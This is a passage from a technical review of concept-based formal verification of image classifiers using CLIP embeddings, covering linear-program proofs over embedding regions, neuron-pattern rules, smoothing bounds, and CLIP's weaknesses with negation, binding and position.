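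For each predicate, Mangal and colleagues measured the share of the class's test images that satisfied it. With CLIP alone, the shares for trucks were consistently high except for predicates involving "text", and results for the other classes were similar. The map produced much the same pattern. When Hu and colleagues looked only at trucks that ResNet18 had classified correctly, the predicates involving "text" still held less often than the other expected predicates, and so did metallic > tail.

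The trouble with "text" may have several causes. Some trucks have no lettering, and the images may score lower for "text" in general, as in the example with "tail". The encoders' difficulty with digits may also contribute, although noticing lettering is easier than reading it. Mangal and colleagues restrict verification to concepts that the vision-language model represents well, which is sensible but would exclude a rule about the word on a stop sign.

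### Wheels or merely trucks?

The high shares are limited as evidence because each is measured over a whole class. If CLIP's "wheels" score rose for anything that looked like a vehicle, whether or not its wheels were visible, nearly every truck would still satisfy wheels > ears, and the validation would give the same result.

The scores that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured suggest that this happens. The average score hardly changed when the concept was missing from images of the linked class, but dropped for the other class. The group of images without the concept scored higher than the group with it in 40% of cases on MonumAI and ImageNet and in 50% on the birds, where CLIP's scores were no better than chance.

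Moayeri and colleagues compared concept strengths with the attribute labels of individual RIVAL10 images and found an AUC of 0.8. But this figure pools all the classes, so a "wheels" score could do well by only distinguishing vehicles from animals. A stricter test would compare the "wheels" scores of trucks whose wheels are visible with those of trucks whose wheels are hidden. RIVAL10's labels would allow this kind of test for any attribute that only some images of a class have.

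If the score responds mainly to the class, the rule "if the model predicts truck, wheels is stronger than ears" is much weaker than its wording suggests. It effectively requires only that images the model labels as trucks have truck-like embeddings.

### The plane that became a ship

For one photograph of a plane, the two versions of rep start from very different embeddings. ResNet18 misclassified the photograph as a ship, while CLIP correctly classified it as a plane. When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space, CLIP's zero-shot classifier also labeled it "ship". In a second example, ResNet18 misclassified a ship as a frog, as did CLIP's zero-shot classifier when given the mapped embedding. CLIP classified the ship correctly from its own embedding.

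Mangal and colleagues call an alignment faithful if the mapped embedding equals CLIP's own embedding for every image. They present the two photographs as evidence that their alignment is not faithful. The failure may come from ResNet18's encoder rather than the map. If the encoder gives a plane nearly the same embedding as a ship, no reasonable map can separate them. Faithful alignment is possible only if the tested model distinguishes everything that CLIP distinguishes.

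Hu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Mangal's, interpret such mismatches as errors in the tested model's encoder. Of the 163 test images that ResNet18 misclassified, CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these, the mapped embedding gave a different class from CLIP's, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder. For the other 84, it gave the right class, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's head. One of these 84 images showed a ship, which ResNet18 labelled a dog even though the mapped embedding gave "ship".

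To test the diagnosis, they randomised a few neurons in either the encoder or the head. With a damaged encoder, the method counted 4,271 encoder errors and 405 head errors. With a damaged head, it counted 101 and 4,571, so it can evidently tell which part is damaged. But the method assumes that the map is good, so it would also count an error in the map as an encoder error. Images that ResNet18 classifies correctly could help separate the two. If the mapped embedding of such an image gives the wrong class, the map is the more likely cause, because ResNet18's own embedding must have contained enough information for the right class.

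Mapping other networks' embeddings into CLIP's space can lose a good deal of information. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* reports a test in which embeddings were mapped into CLIP's space and back. The score of a linear classifier for "horns", trained on the original embeddings, fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for a ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, whose embeddings must be reduced from 4,096 numbers to CLIP's 512.

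The choice between the two versions of rep affects which mistakes a specification can catch. For example, the rule "if the model predicts ship, wet is stronger than wings" could be applied to the photograph of the plane. CLIP's own embedding resembles a plane, so wings would probably be stronger, and the rule would expose ResNet18's mistake. The mapped embedding resembles a ship, so wet may well be stronger, in which case the rule would miss the mistake. The first version compares the classifier with a separate model, whereas the second checks whether the classifier's prediction agrees with its own embedding. Mangal and colleagues chose the second for their proofs about ResNet18, which means the solver doesn't have to encode either image encoder.

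## What has been proved with vision-language concept predicates?

Mangal and colleagues tried to prove rules such as "if the model predicts truck, wheels is stronger than ears" for ResNet18 and for CLIP used as a classifier. They found a counterexample to every rule for CLIP. For ResNet18, rules held only in small regions of its embedding space, and each of the three regions where every rule held contained one image. Each check took at most a few seconds because the solver did not have to analyse an encoder.

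### Why the encoder drops out

A Con_spec formula has only two kinds of basic statement, such as predict(truck) and wheels > ears. ResNet18's head computes its prediction from the embedding w = f_enc(x), so w determines whether predict(truck) is true. When rep computes concept strengths from the mapped embedding Mw + d, the strength of wheels is the cosine similarity between Mw + d and the direction for "wheels", so w also determines whether wheels > ears is true. Two images with the same embedding w then satisfy exactly the same formulas.

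Mangal and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about verification:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

Here f_enc(B) is the set of embeddings of all images in the scope B, and rep′ computes concept strengths directly from an embedding. The proof starts with the two basic statements, which have the same truth value on both sides. "Not", "and" and "or" only combine truth values, so longer formulas agree too. Both sides cover the same cases because f_enc(B) contains exactly the embeddings of the images in B.

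The theorem would fail if the concept strengths for ResNet18 were computed from CLIP's own embedding. Two images could then have the same ResNet18 embedding but different CLIP embeddings, and the solver would need both encoders to work out which pairs of embeddings can occur together.

If B is a box of pixel values, f_enc(B) is a complicated set that can be determined only by analyzing the encoder. Mangal and colleagues instead define a box, which they call a focus region, directly in embedding space. A proof over this box covers every image whose embedding falls inside it, and anyone can check a new image by running the encoder once.

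### From a rule to a linear program

To check the rule predict(c) → con₁ > con₂, the solver looks for an embedding that the head assigns to class c although con₁ is not stronger than con₂. ResNet18's head is a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores. The score of class k is A_k · w + b_k, where A_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. The embedding has to meet these conditions:

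- Box: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 entries.
- Class: (A_c − A_k) · w + b_c − b_k ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k.
- Affine map: z = Mw + d, which gives the matching vector in CLIP's space.
- Negated strength predicate: cos(z, q₂) ≥ cos(z, q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the directions that CLIP's text encoder gives for the two concepts.

Only the last condition is not linear as written, but |z| cancels from the comparison, which leaves

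z · (q₂/|q₂| − q₁/|q₁|) ≥ 0.

This is linear in z and therefore in w, so the whole problem is a linear program with no ReLU neurons and no case splits.

To measure how badly a rule can fail, Mangal and colleagues also replaced the 0 on the right-hand side with a variable ε and had the solver maximize it. If the largest ε is negative, no embedding in the box breaks the rule.

They report results only for rules with the prediction before the arrow. A rule that ends in predict(truck) takes more work, because the negation of predict(truck) is true if any of the nine other classes scores at least as high as truck, and the solver has to consider each one.

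### An example with two numbers

Suppose embeddings have two entries, a and b, and the affine map leaves them unchanged. Let the direction for "wheels" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "ears" (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The head predicts "truck" when 2a − b is at least 0.5. Without the division by |z|, the strength of ears minus the strength of wheels is

(0.6a + 0.8b) − (0.8a + 0.6b) = 0.2(b − a).

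The rule "truck implies wheels > ears" therefore fails wherever the head predicts "truck" and b is at least as large as a.

When a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1.5, the solver finds that 0.2(b − a) is largest at (1, 1.5). At that point 2a − b is exactly 0.5 and the head still predicts "truck", but the rule fails by 0.1. If b is capped at 0.9, the largest value is 0.2(0.9 − 1) = −0.02, which is negative, so the rule is proved for the smaller box.

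The violation of 0.1 is the difference between the two cosine similarities multiplied by the embedding's length. At (1, 1.5), the cosine similarities are about 0.998 for ears and 0.943 for wheels, a difference of 0.055. The embedding's length is about 1.8, so the product is about 0.1.

### Three ways to draw a region for ResNet18

Mangal and colleagues tested only rules whose strength predicate held with over 95% probability on the training images. Attempts to cover all possible inputs usually failed without producing a useful counterexample. They therefore built boxes from RIVAL10 images, always taking the smallest and largest value of each embedding entry over a chosen group:

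- A1 uses all images that ResNet18 assigns to the class.
- A2 uses only those that it assigns to the class correctly.
- A3 splits the images of a class into groups with similar neuron patterns and draws a box for each. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The violations were lower for A2 than for A1, and generally lower still for A3. With the larger truck regions, the rule for rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation, while wheels > colored-eyes had a high one. Mangal and colleagues take a low violation as a sign that the predicate probably holds when ResNet18 predicts "truck". But the violation is measured at the worst vector in the box, so a rule with a high violation may still hold for nearly every photograph.

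Violations were also certain to fall. The images for A2 are a subset of those for A1, so the A2 box lies inside the A1 box and its worst case cannot be worse. The same applies to the A3 boxes, whose images are subsets of those that ResNet18 assigns to the class. Comparing the A3 boxes with boxes around random groups of equally many images could show whether neuron patterns pick out images that the model treats alike.

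Different A3 boxes seemed to satisfy different rules. Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations, but each held only one image, so the lower and upper bounds of every entry were equal. A proof over such a box amounts to evaluating the rules on one photograph, although it formally covers any other image with the same 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues compare their proofs to local robustness proofs, which also hold only in small regions.

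### Counterexamples that may match no image

As in Cheng and colleagues' search, a vector that breaks a rule may not come from any image. In the two-number example, suppose the box comes from two truck photographs with embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 1.5). Both satisfy wheels > ears, because a is larger than b in each. The counterexample (1, 1.5) takes its first entry from the first embedding and its second from the other, and perhaps no photograph has that embedding.

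With 512 entries, the solver can combine extreme values in far more ways. If each entry could raise the violation by only 0.01, all of them together could raise it by 5.12. The class condition rules out some combinations, but it is only nine inequalities.

Cheng and colleagues also limited the differences between entries, which can exclude such vectors. In the example, a − b is 1 for one photograph and 0.5 for the other. If a − b must also lie between 0.5 and 1, the rule holds throughout the region.

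One could shrink the region further, to the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the photographs' embeddings. In the example, this is the line segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1.5). A strength predicate is a linear inequality, so if it holds for every photograph, it holds throughout the hull. Checking the photographs one by one is therefore enough, and no solver is needed. A box also covers points outside the hull, but some of these points may not correspond to any image.

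But some counterexamples may be real. RIVAL10 has roughly 2,100 training images per class. If the 95% requirement applies to the images of one class, a predicate can fail on about 100 truck images and still qualify. If ResNet18 classifies even one of those images as a truck, and that image was used to define the region, the rule cannot be proved over that region. Checking each rule on the photographs before trying to prove it would reveal these cases.

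Mangal and colleagues attribute many violations to noise in the regions, and point out that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attacks that start from a photograph and change its pixels, so every vector they produce comes from an image. They also object that Mangal and colleagues read all concepts from one layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later.

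### The attempt on CLIP itself

When CLIP is the classifier, the class condition also compares cosine similarities, between the image and the captions for each class. The length of the image embedding again cancels, so the problem is a linear program.

For each class, Mangal and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every embedding entry over the training images. They then defined a region in which each entry lies between μ − γσ and μ + γσ, with γ set to 0.25, 1 or 2. They checked 37 rules for trucks and 32 for cars, and the solver found a counterexample to every one, even in the smallest region. The counterexamples violated the rules by around 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and about 6 at γ = 2. Two cosine similarities cannot differ by more than 2, so these figures also reflect the length of the embeddings.

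Mangal and colleagues suggest checking a softer predicate, which would presumably allow con₁ to be slightly weaker than con₂. Someone would then have to choose a tolerance, although strength predicates were meant to avoid thresholds.

A diffusion model was used to generate pictures from the mean embedding, to check that the regions correspond to realistic images. The pictures for "car" showed recognisable car features. This tests only the centre of the region, and the region as a whole may contain very few real embeddings. A normally distributed number lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95.4% of the time. If an embedding's 512 entries were independent, all of them would lie within that range for only about one image in 20 billion. Real entries are correlated, so the true share is probably higher, and counting the training embeddings inside each region would show how much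 higher. The CLIP regions may have excluded most photographs while still being too large for a proof.

### How Prophecy finds neuron patterns

The groups for the A3 boxes came from a 2019 method, which *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents as a complete tool. A user supplies a trained network, a set of images and an output property, such as "the network predicts 5". Prophecy records the neuron values in a chosen layer for each image and trains a decision tree to predict from them whether the property holds. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is positive and neuron 0 is not, the label is 1".

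The tool can then try to prove the rule that fits the most training images. It draws one box around the pixel values of these images and another around their neuron values. For each other label, it uses the solver Marabou to check whether an input inside both boxes can receive that label. If the proof fails or takes too long, the tool narrows the neuron box to the values of one image, and if necessary the pixel box as well. The final check always succeeds because it covers a single image, so a successful proof means little unless one knows which region it covers.

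On handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds without any narrowing. The rule fits 4,332 training images, but it concerns a layer of ten neurons that appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires a score above 2,202 for 5 and below 1,779 for every other digit except 9, so it nearly restates the prediction. A rule for the digit 2 used the preceding layer, which has 32 neurons, and fits 917 training images. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, and the process took 20 minutes.

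Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to a larger version of CLIP that classified images of cars and trucks. They looked for rules that distinguish correct classifications from mistakes, using a layer with 263,168 values per image. Prophecy found rules in 81 seconds, but the researchers tested them only on data and did not prove any.

Both rules were always right on the training images but did not generalise to the test images. The reported percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 (67.1%) correctly. Among the 103 images that satisfied the rule for correct classification, CLIP classified 67.0% correctly. Of the 11 that satisfied the rule for mistakes, only four were mistakes. With 263,168 values and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find values that separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones by chance.

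A second experiment divided images into four categories, by whether they showed a car or a truck and whether they were classified correctly. About 59% of the images that satisfied the rule for correctly classified cars belonged to that category, compared with about 34% of all test images. The result for trucks was similar. These rules probably did better because they only had to help distinguish cars from trucks. The rules for mistakes still found few of them.

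### Deeper heads, encoders and larger models

Theorem 1 also holds for heads with several layers, but the solver would then have to handle the cases of each ReLU neuron, as in ordinary network verification. No one appears to have published a proof of a strength predicate for such a head, or for a whole vision model starting from its pixels.

Follow-up work by overlapping teams has not extended the region proofs. Hu and colleagues use strength predicates to monitor a network while it runs. They compare the predicates a new image satisfies with the typical patterns for correct and incorrect classifications, and detect misclassifications and adversarial images with about 80% accuracy. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* considers one image at a time and tests whether the prediction stays the same when the method erases other concepts from the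 embedding. It avoids checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of 300 concepts by assuming that restoring a concept never changes the prediction. The experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

Proofs that start from pixels are still limited to much smaller vision models. The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP uses as its image encoder here. Ladner and colleagues explain that the team behind this benchmark used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the scope allowed each value to change by only 1/255. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which speeds up the search for proofs, uses a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in CLIP's image encoder in Mangal and colleagues' experiments.

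Memory is one obstacle to verifying large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split a network's weights between two graphics processors and completed a proof for a ResNet that sorts small images into 100 classes. In the full search, most of the memory went to values that the verifier optimises for each neuron, so splitting the weights helps only partly. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a proof is possible. *Veriphi* (2026) reports robustness proofs for four of ten planning problems with a 105.8-million-parameter model for Airbus logistics.

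Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee for a full-size encoder without encoding it in a solver. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's embeddings over many noisy copies of an image and apply this to CLIP and similar models. Let S be (1 + m)/2, where m is the average cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the clean one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker changes the image by a distance of at most ε, the smoothed embedding of the changed image has a cosine similarity with the clean embedding of at least

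2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function, provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. For m = 0.9 and ε = σ/2, the bound is about 0.75.

A strength predicate would usually need a much tighter bound. Suppose an image scores 0.24 for wheels and 0.20 for ears, and the two concept directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The embedding is then only about 3.6 degrees from the nearest vector with equal scores for both concepts. Guaranteeing that wheels stays stronger would require a bound of about 0.998, whereas 0.75 allows the embedding to turn by about 41 degrees. Xia and colleagues state their certified radius for a similarity of 0.5, which allows 60 degrees.

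In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify small networks that researchers attach to a language model's layers to translate its hidden vectors into labelled features. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, take the convex hull of the resulting vectors at each layer, and bound how far the attached network's output can differ from what it is meant to reproduce. This still requires a solver because the attached networks are not linear. They treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model. For one layer of GPT-2, special training reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay in the top 20 for every vector in the hull.

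## Do vision-language embeddings mean what the words mean?

CLIP's text encoder produces directions that match single, common nouns well enough for CLIP to sort photographs into classes. The match is much worse when a caption says that something is absent, pairs colours with objects, gives a number or describes a position. A specification writer who adds a phrase like "a pedestrian to the left of a car" to the concept list depends on the embedding to capture this kind of detail.

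### Captions with "no" in them

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested CLIP on photographs with four captions each, only one of them true. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the true caption named something in the picture, and 3% of the time when it named something as absent. The second figure is below the 25% expected from guessing because the false captions often mention a visible object. Given a photograph of a dog, CLIP tends to choose "This image does not include a dog" over "This image does not include a cat".

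When the team plotted the embeddings of affirmative and negated captions, the two groups overlapped. A version of CLIP trained specifically on negation separated them, but it gave "no dog" and "no cat" almost the same embedding. Larger encoders were no better.

*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It models an image embedding as a list of concept strengths, positive for concepts in the picture and zero for the rest. If the caption "a cat without a dog" has weight 1 for cat and weight β for dog, it scores 1 with a picture of a cat, (1, 0), and 1 + β with a picture of a cat and a dog, (1, 1). The caption therefore fits the cat-only picture better only if β is negative.

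Training raises the score between a caption and its own pictures. Pictures that match this caption have no dog in them, so their dog entry is 0. β therefore doesn't affect their score, and training doesn't push it below zero. Caption embeddings also have a fixed length, so any weight on "dog" leaves less for "cat", and the best value is β = 0. At that value, a dog in the picture doesn't change the score, so the two pictures tie.

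This proof covers only half of CLIP's training. The other half lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, and could make β negative if a batch included a cat with a dog. Kim and colleagues expect this to have little effect, partly because only 0.7% of the captions in one large training set contain a negation word. They also argue that the model would mostly learn a general response to "without", which appears in every such caption, and very little about dogs.

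Training on negated captions helps somewhat. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of them, many in sets of four with one true answer, and its accuracy on everyday photographs rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. Such gains may not carry over to other tests. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuned model scored 62.6% on one negation test and 10.2% on another, although the two tests may not be equally hard. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that negation is easier to read from the middle layers of CLIP's text encoder than from the late ones, so some of the information seems to fade before it reaches the embedding.

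### Moving "not" into the formula

Con_spec users can avoid negated captions altogether. The formula contains the "not", and the text encoder only receives the word "dog".

Kim and colleagues repair CLIP-like models in much the same way. They split "a cat without a dog" into its two concepts, remove the dog direction from the caption's embedding and subtract a penalty if the image itself scores high for "dog". With one wanted concept, the penalty is proportional to

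σ(50 · (s_dog − s_cat)) − 1/4,

where s_dog and s_cat are the image's cosine similarities with the two concepts and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. For similarities of 0.24 for dog and 0.22 for cat, the first term is 0.73. If the dog similarity is only 0.16, it is 0.05. The penalty is therefore a soft version of the strength predicate dog > cat. On the four-caption test, it raised the accuracy of SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, from 23.9% to 81.0%. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also starts from two affirmative captions, and looks for images near the first and outside the neighbourhood of the second.

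This removes the confusion over the word "no", but Con_spec still has no reliable test for absence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an image can score high for a concept that isn't in it. They rejected a fixed threshold for "dog" because some images score high for every concept. That is a good reason to compare concepts within one image, as strength predicates do.

### Which object is red?

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this again on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly between 50% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

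Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no model can avoid this if it represents each image and each caption by one unit vector and compares them by cosine similarity. Their argument goes as follows:

- An image of a car and a ball should be similar to images of either object and dissimilar to everything else. The vector that does this best points along car + ball.
- A red car should still be more similar to a black car than to a ball, so colour can only make a small difference. Its embedding is something like car + 0.5 · red.
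- A red car with a black ball then has the embedding car + ball + 0.5 · red + 0.5 · black, up to its length. A black car with a red ball has the same one.

If two images have the same embedding, every caption scores the same for both. The paper's abstract states that no vision-language embedding space can have any two of these four abilities at once: recognising basic content, binding attributes to objects, representing positions and representing negation. The proofs cover only the pairs that include recognising basic content.

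Even those proofs depend on more than the stated requirements. Kang and colleagues require some similarities to be larger than others, but the first step of their proof picks the single best vector for a particular sum of similarities. Suppose the embedding space has a spare coordinate, which is 0.2 for an image of a red car with a black ball and −0.2 for a black car with a red ball. Both images are still more similar to "car" and "ball" than to "dog", but their embeddings differ. The argument makes it plausible that a model trained mainly to name objects will neglect binding, but it doesn't rule out a space that represents both objects and binding.

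CLIP's actual embeddings do differ in this way. Koishigarina and colleagues trained separate linear classifiers on image and text embeddings to predict the colour of a given object. The classifiers were right for 95% to 99% of the images and at least 99% of the captions, including combinations of object and colour not seen in training. For images, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. Both kinds of embedding contain the colour information, but they encode it along different directions, so their dot product does not reflect it.

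Applying a single matrix to the text embeddings largely fixed the problem in the generated scenes, raising the share of correct choices to 94–97%. The score is still one dot product between two vectors, which is hard to reconcile with an impossibility result. On real photographs, performance on one attribute test rose only from 63% to 69%, and the adjusted model became slightly worse at classifying single objects.

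This repair would suit a verifier because the matrix changes the concept directions before the solver starts, which keeps a strength predicate a single linear inequality.

### Positions and opposites

Kang and colleagues' argument about positions has a similar gap. Suppose image 1 fits three captions, image 2 fits only the first two and image 3 fits only the third. Image 1 shares at least one caption with each of the others, so it should be somewhat similar to both. The proof builds each embedding by adding the directions of the captions that fit and subtracting the rest. If the three directions are perpendicular and of length 1, image 1 has a dot product of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with image 2 and −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 with image 3. The −1 conflicts with the expected similarity, but leaving out the captions that don't fit, instead of subtracting them, gives 2 and 1 and removes the conflict.

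They derive that the best direction for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the direction for "chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although most pictures fit both negated captions. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, training would not reach that opposite direction, because it stops at a weight of zero.

Existing vision-language embeddings handle position badly. When Kang and colleagues had CLIP choose between four captions that placed an object differently, it was right 30.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their method, which reached 63.7%, computes the similarity of every word with every patch of the image and scores the resulting grid with a small network. A verifier would have to encode that network and handle all the patch vectors, so a rule about position would no longer be one inequality over one embedding.

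### Pictures that differ in one detail

Earlier tests paired quite different pictures, which made the right match easier to find. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to make pairs that differ in one respect, such as the colour of a tin. On average, 8% of the pixels change between the two pictures, compared with about 97% in several earlier tests. Each picture has its own caption, and a model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A model that gave random scores would pass one time in six (16.7%).

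All 22 CLIP-like models scored below that. An early CLIP passed 4.4% of the tests and the best model, a version of SigLIP2, passed 13.9%. The results for colours and materials show where the models fail:

| Edit | Pass rate across the 22 models |
|---|---|
| One object changes colour | 17.2% to 52.4% |
| Two objects swap colours | at most 5.8% for 21 models, 18.6% for the other |
| One object changes material | 1.7% to 16.4% |
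| Two objects swap materials | 0.0% to 4.3% |

Models can often tell that a colour has changed, but can hardly ever tell which object now has which colour. Delisle and Perona conclude from the low scores on swaps that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing. A simpler explanation is that each score may be just one amount for the picture plus another for the caption. The two correct scores would then have the same total as the two wrong ones, so they couldn't both be higher than the wrong scores they are compared with. Such a model would fail every test without preferring either pairing.

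Edits to the number and positions of objects were among the hardest. Delisle and Perona also mention a separate test in which an early CLIP chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when that caption contained "on" and 22.3% of the time when it contained "under". CLIP evidently favours the word "on" whatever the picture shows. A concept such as "a pedestrian to the left of a car" would therefore mostly measure whether the image contains a pedestrian and a car, and "two wheels" may differ little from "wheels".

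### The gap between images and text

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, so even an image and its own caption have fairly low cosine similarity. Schrodi and colleagues (2024), cited by Koishigarina and colleagues, attribute this gap to an information imbalance, in that a photograph shows far more than its caption mentions.

Comparing two concepts removes part of the problem. Suppose all text directions share an offset h and all image embeddings share an offset g. An image z + g then has this difference in strength between two concepts, before the division by its length:

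(z + g) · (c₁ + h) − (z + g) · (c₂ + h) = z · (c₁ − c₂) + g · (c₁ − c₂)

The text offset h cancels completely. The image offset g cancels only if it is perpendicular to the difference between the two concept directions. Otherwise it biases the comparison toward the same concept in every image, which may be one reason "text" does so poorly against "tail". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* subtracts the average image embedding first, which removes this term as well.

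Embeddings are also packed unevenly within each region of the space. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) points out that cosine similarity ignores this density. A similarity of 0.25 may be ordinary in a dense part of the space and unusual in a sparse one, and comparing two cosines doesn't correct for that.

### The choice of words

Delisle and Perona wrote a short, a medium and a long caption for each picture, using the same phrase for the edited detail in all three. Most models scored two or three percentage points lower with the long captions than with the short ones. The best SigLIP2 model, for example, fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. The extra words were accurate but diluted the phrase about the edited detail. DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions and several shorter excerpts of each, scored about the same at every length.

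Mangal and colleagues average over caption templates, which evens out differences in the surrounding words but not in the name of the concept. "Wheels" and "tyres" have different directions, so a proof for one doesn't apply to the other. A specification writer could list several names for a concept and require the rule to hold for each. With ResNet18's linear head, this would add only a few linear programs.

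CLIP may also confuse terms whose embeddings are too close together. Dankworth and Schwalbe give "circle" and "octagon" as an example, but don't test it. Such confusion would matter for the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign". If the specification compares "octagonal" only with irrelevant concepts such as "ears", a round red no-entry sign may well count as octagonal, and the rule would then require the classifier to call it a stop sign. Adding octagonal > circular to the condition would help only if CLIP's directions for the two words separate the shapes.

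### Small changes to the image

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested CLIP, SigLIP and a model that answers in text on street photographs they had blurred, darkened or partly covered. They report that the models named objects that weren't there and missed pedestrians and traffic signs. They call the damage to the images moderate because a separate network could still label the pixels reasonably well. That description fits the mildest darkening, which lowered this network's score from 77 to 73, but not the strongest, which lowered it to 26.

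An attacker can make changes that are much harder to see. CLIP's image encoder is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient of the difference between two concept strengths to find which pixels to alter. Such an attack does not invalidate a proof over a focus region. If the new embedding leaves the region, the proof no longer covers the image, and a monitor can detect this. If the embedding stays inside, the rule still holds for the concept strengths, but the image may score high for wheels without showing any.

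The usual defence, training the encoder on attacked images, makes attacks harder but guarantees nothing. Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee, but within Xia and colleagues' certified radius the embedding may still turn by up to 60 degrees. In Delisle and Perona's data, the CLIP embeddings of two unrelated scenes have an average cosine similarity of 0.609, or about 52 degrees, while those of a picture and its edited version average 0.986, or about 10 degrees. If the smoothed embeddings are spread out similarly, an attack within the certified radius could still make one scene look like another.

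### Newer models and safer vocabularies

Newer encoders are better at detecting that something has changed, but they still handle binding and negation poorly. SigLIP2 passes about three times as many of Delisle and Perona's tests as an early CLIP, but random scores would pass more. Without Kim and colleagues' repair, SigLIP2's accuracy on negated captions is no better than guessing. Only DreamLIP passes more than 5.8% of the colour swaps, so richer captions in training may help with binding.

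Models that read the image and the text together and answer in words can do better. On 200 of the edited pairs, Delisle and Perona measured 42.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 12% and 13% for two smaller models. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that 20 such models also lost a good deal of accuracy when a question contained a negation, and that accuracy fell and then rose with model size. More recent models may well have improved further. But a specification that relied on a model of this kind would need the whole model in the query, whereas CLIP's text encoder contributes only a few fixed vectors.

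Mangal and colleagues advise verifying only well-represented concepts, which avoids the worst failures by excluding numbers, positions and pairings of colours with objects. This leaves mostly single objects and simple properties, and even the best model fails to detect a change of colour about half the time. Their class-wide validation on RIVAL10 can't identify the reliable concepts, but comparing scores for original and edited images could. If removing the wheels from a picture of a truck hardly changes the score for "wheels", the concept doesn't belong in a specification.

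## Can a requirement in plain language be checked one image at a time?

A Con_spec formula contains CLIP's concept directions, so an error in the direction for "wheels" becomes part of any proof about wheels. Elboher and colleagues use learned models only to write the specification for a single photograph. A person can inspect that specification before the proof starts, and the verifier then needs only the classifier and a region of pixels.

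### From a sentence to a region of pixels

Their main example is the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." Given this sentence and a photograph, the pipeline takes five steps:

1. Parsing: a language model extracts an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude".
2. Detection: Grounding DINO searches the photograph for the object and returns the coordinates of a box.
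3. Approval: the user looks at the box. If the user rejects it, the pipeline stops and answers "unknown".
4. Generation: a program turns the box and the operation into a constraint on pixels.
5. Verification: an existing verifier checks the constraint without any modification.

For a classifier N and a photograph x, the constraint is:

for every image x′ in B(x, box): N(x′) = N(x)

B(x, box) is the set of images produced by masking the box in image x. This is local robustness with a different input scope, because every pixel outside the box keeps its value. If the beak fills 20 by 15 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, only 900 of the 150,528 color values can change.

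Like any local robustness query, the constraint requires only that the label stay the same, even if it is wrong. The bird classifier in the experiments is right about 75% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of photographs, a proof would show that a wrong label is stable.

"Occluded" also has to become a set of pixel values. The parser's list of supported operations includes "remove", "add noise" and changes in brightness, contrast, angle and size, but not "occlude". Filling the box with grey gives a single image, which can be checked by running the classifier once, without a verifier. Allowing every possible value in the box requires a verifier, but then B also contains images in which the bird has another species' beak, and a changed label might be reasonable for those.

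### What the experiments measured

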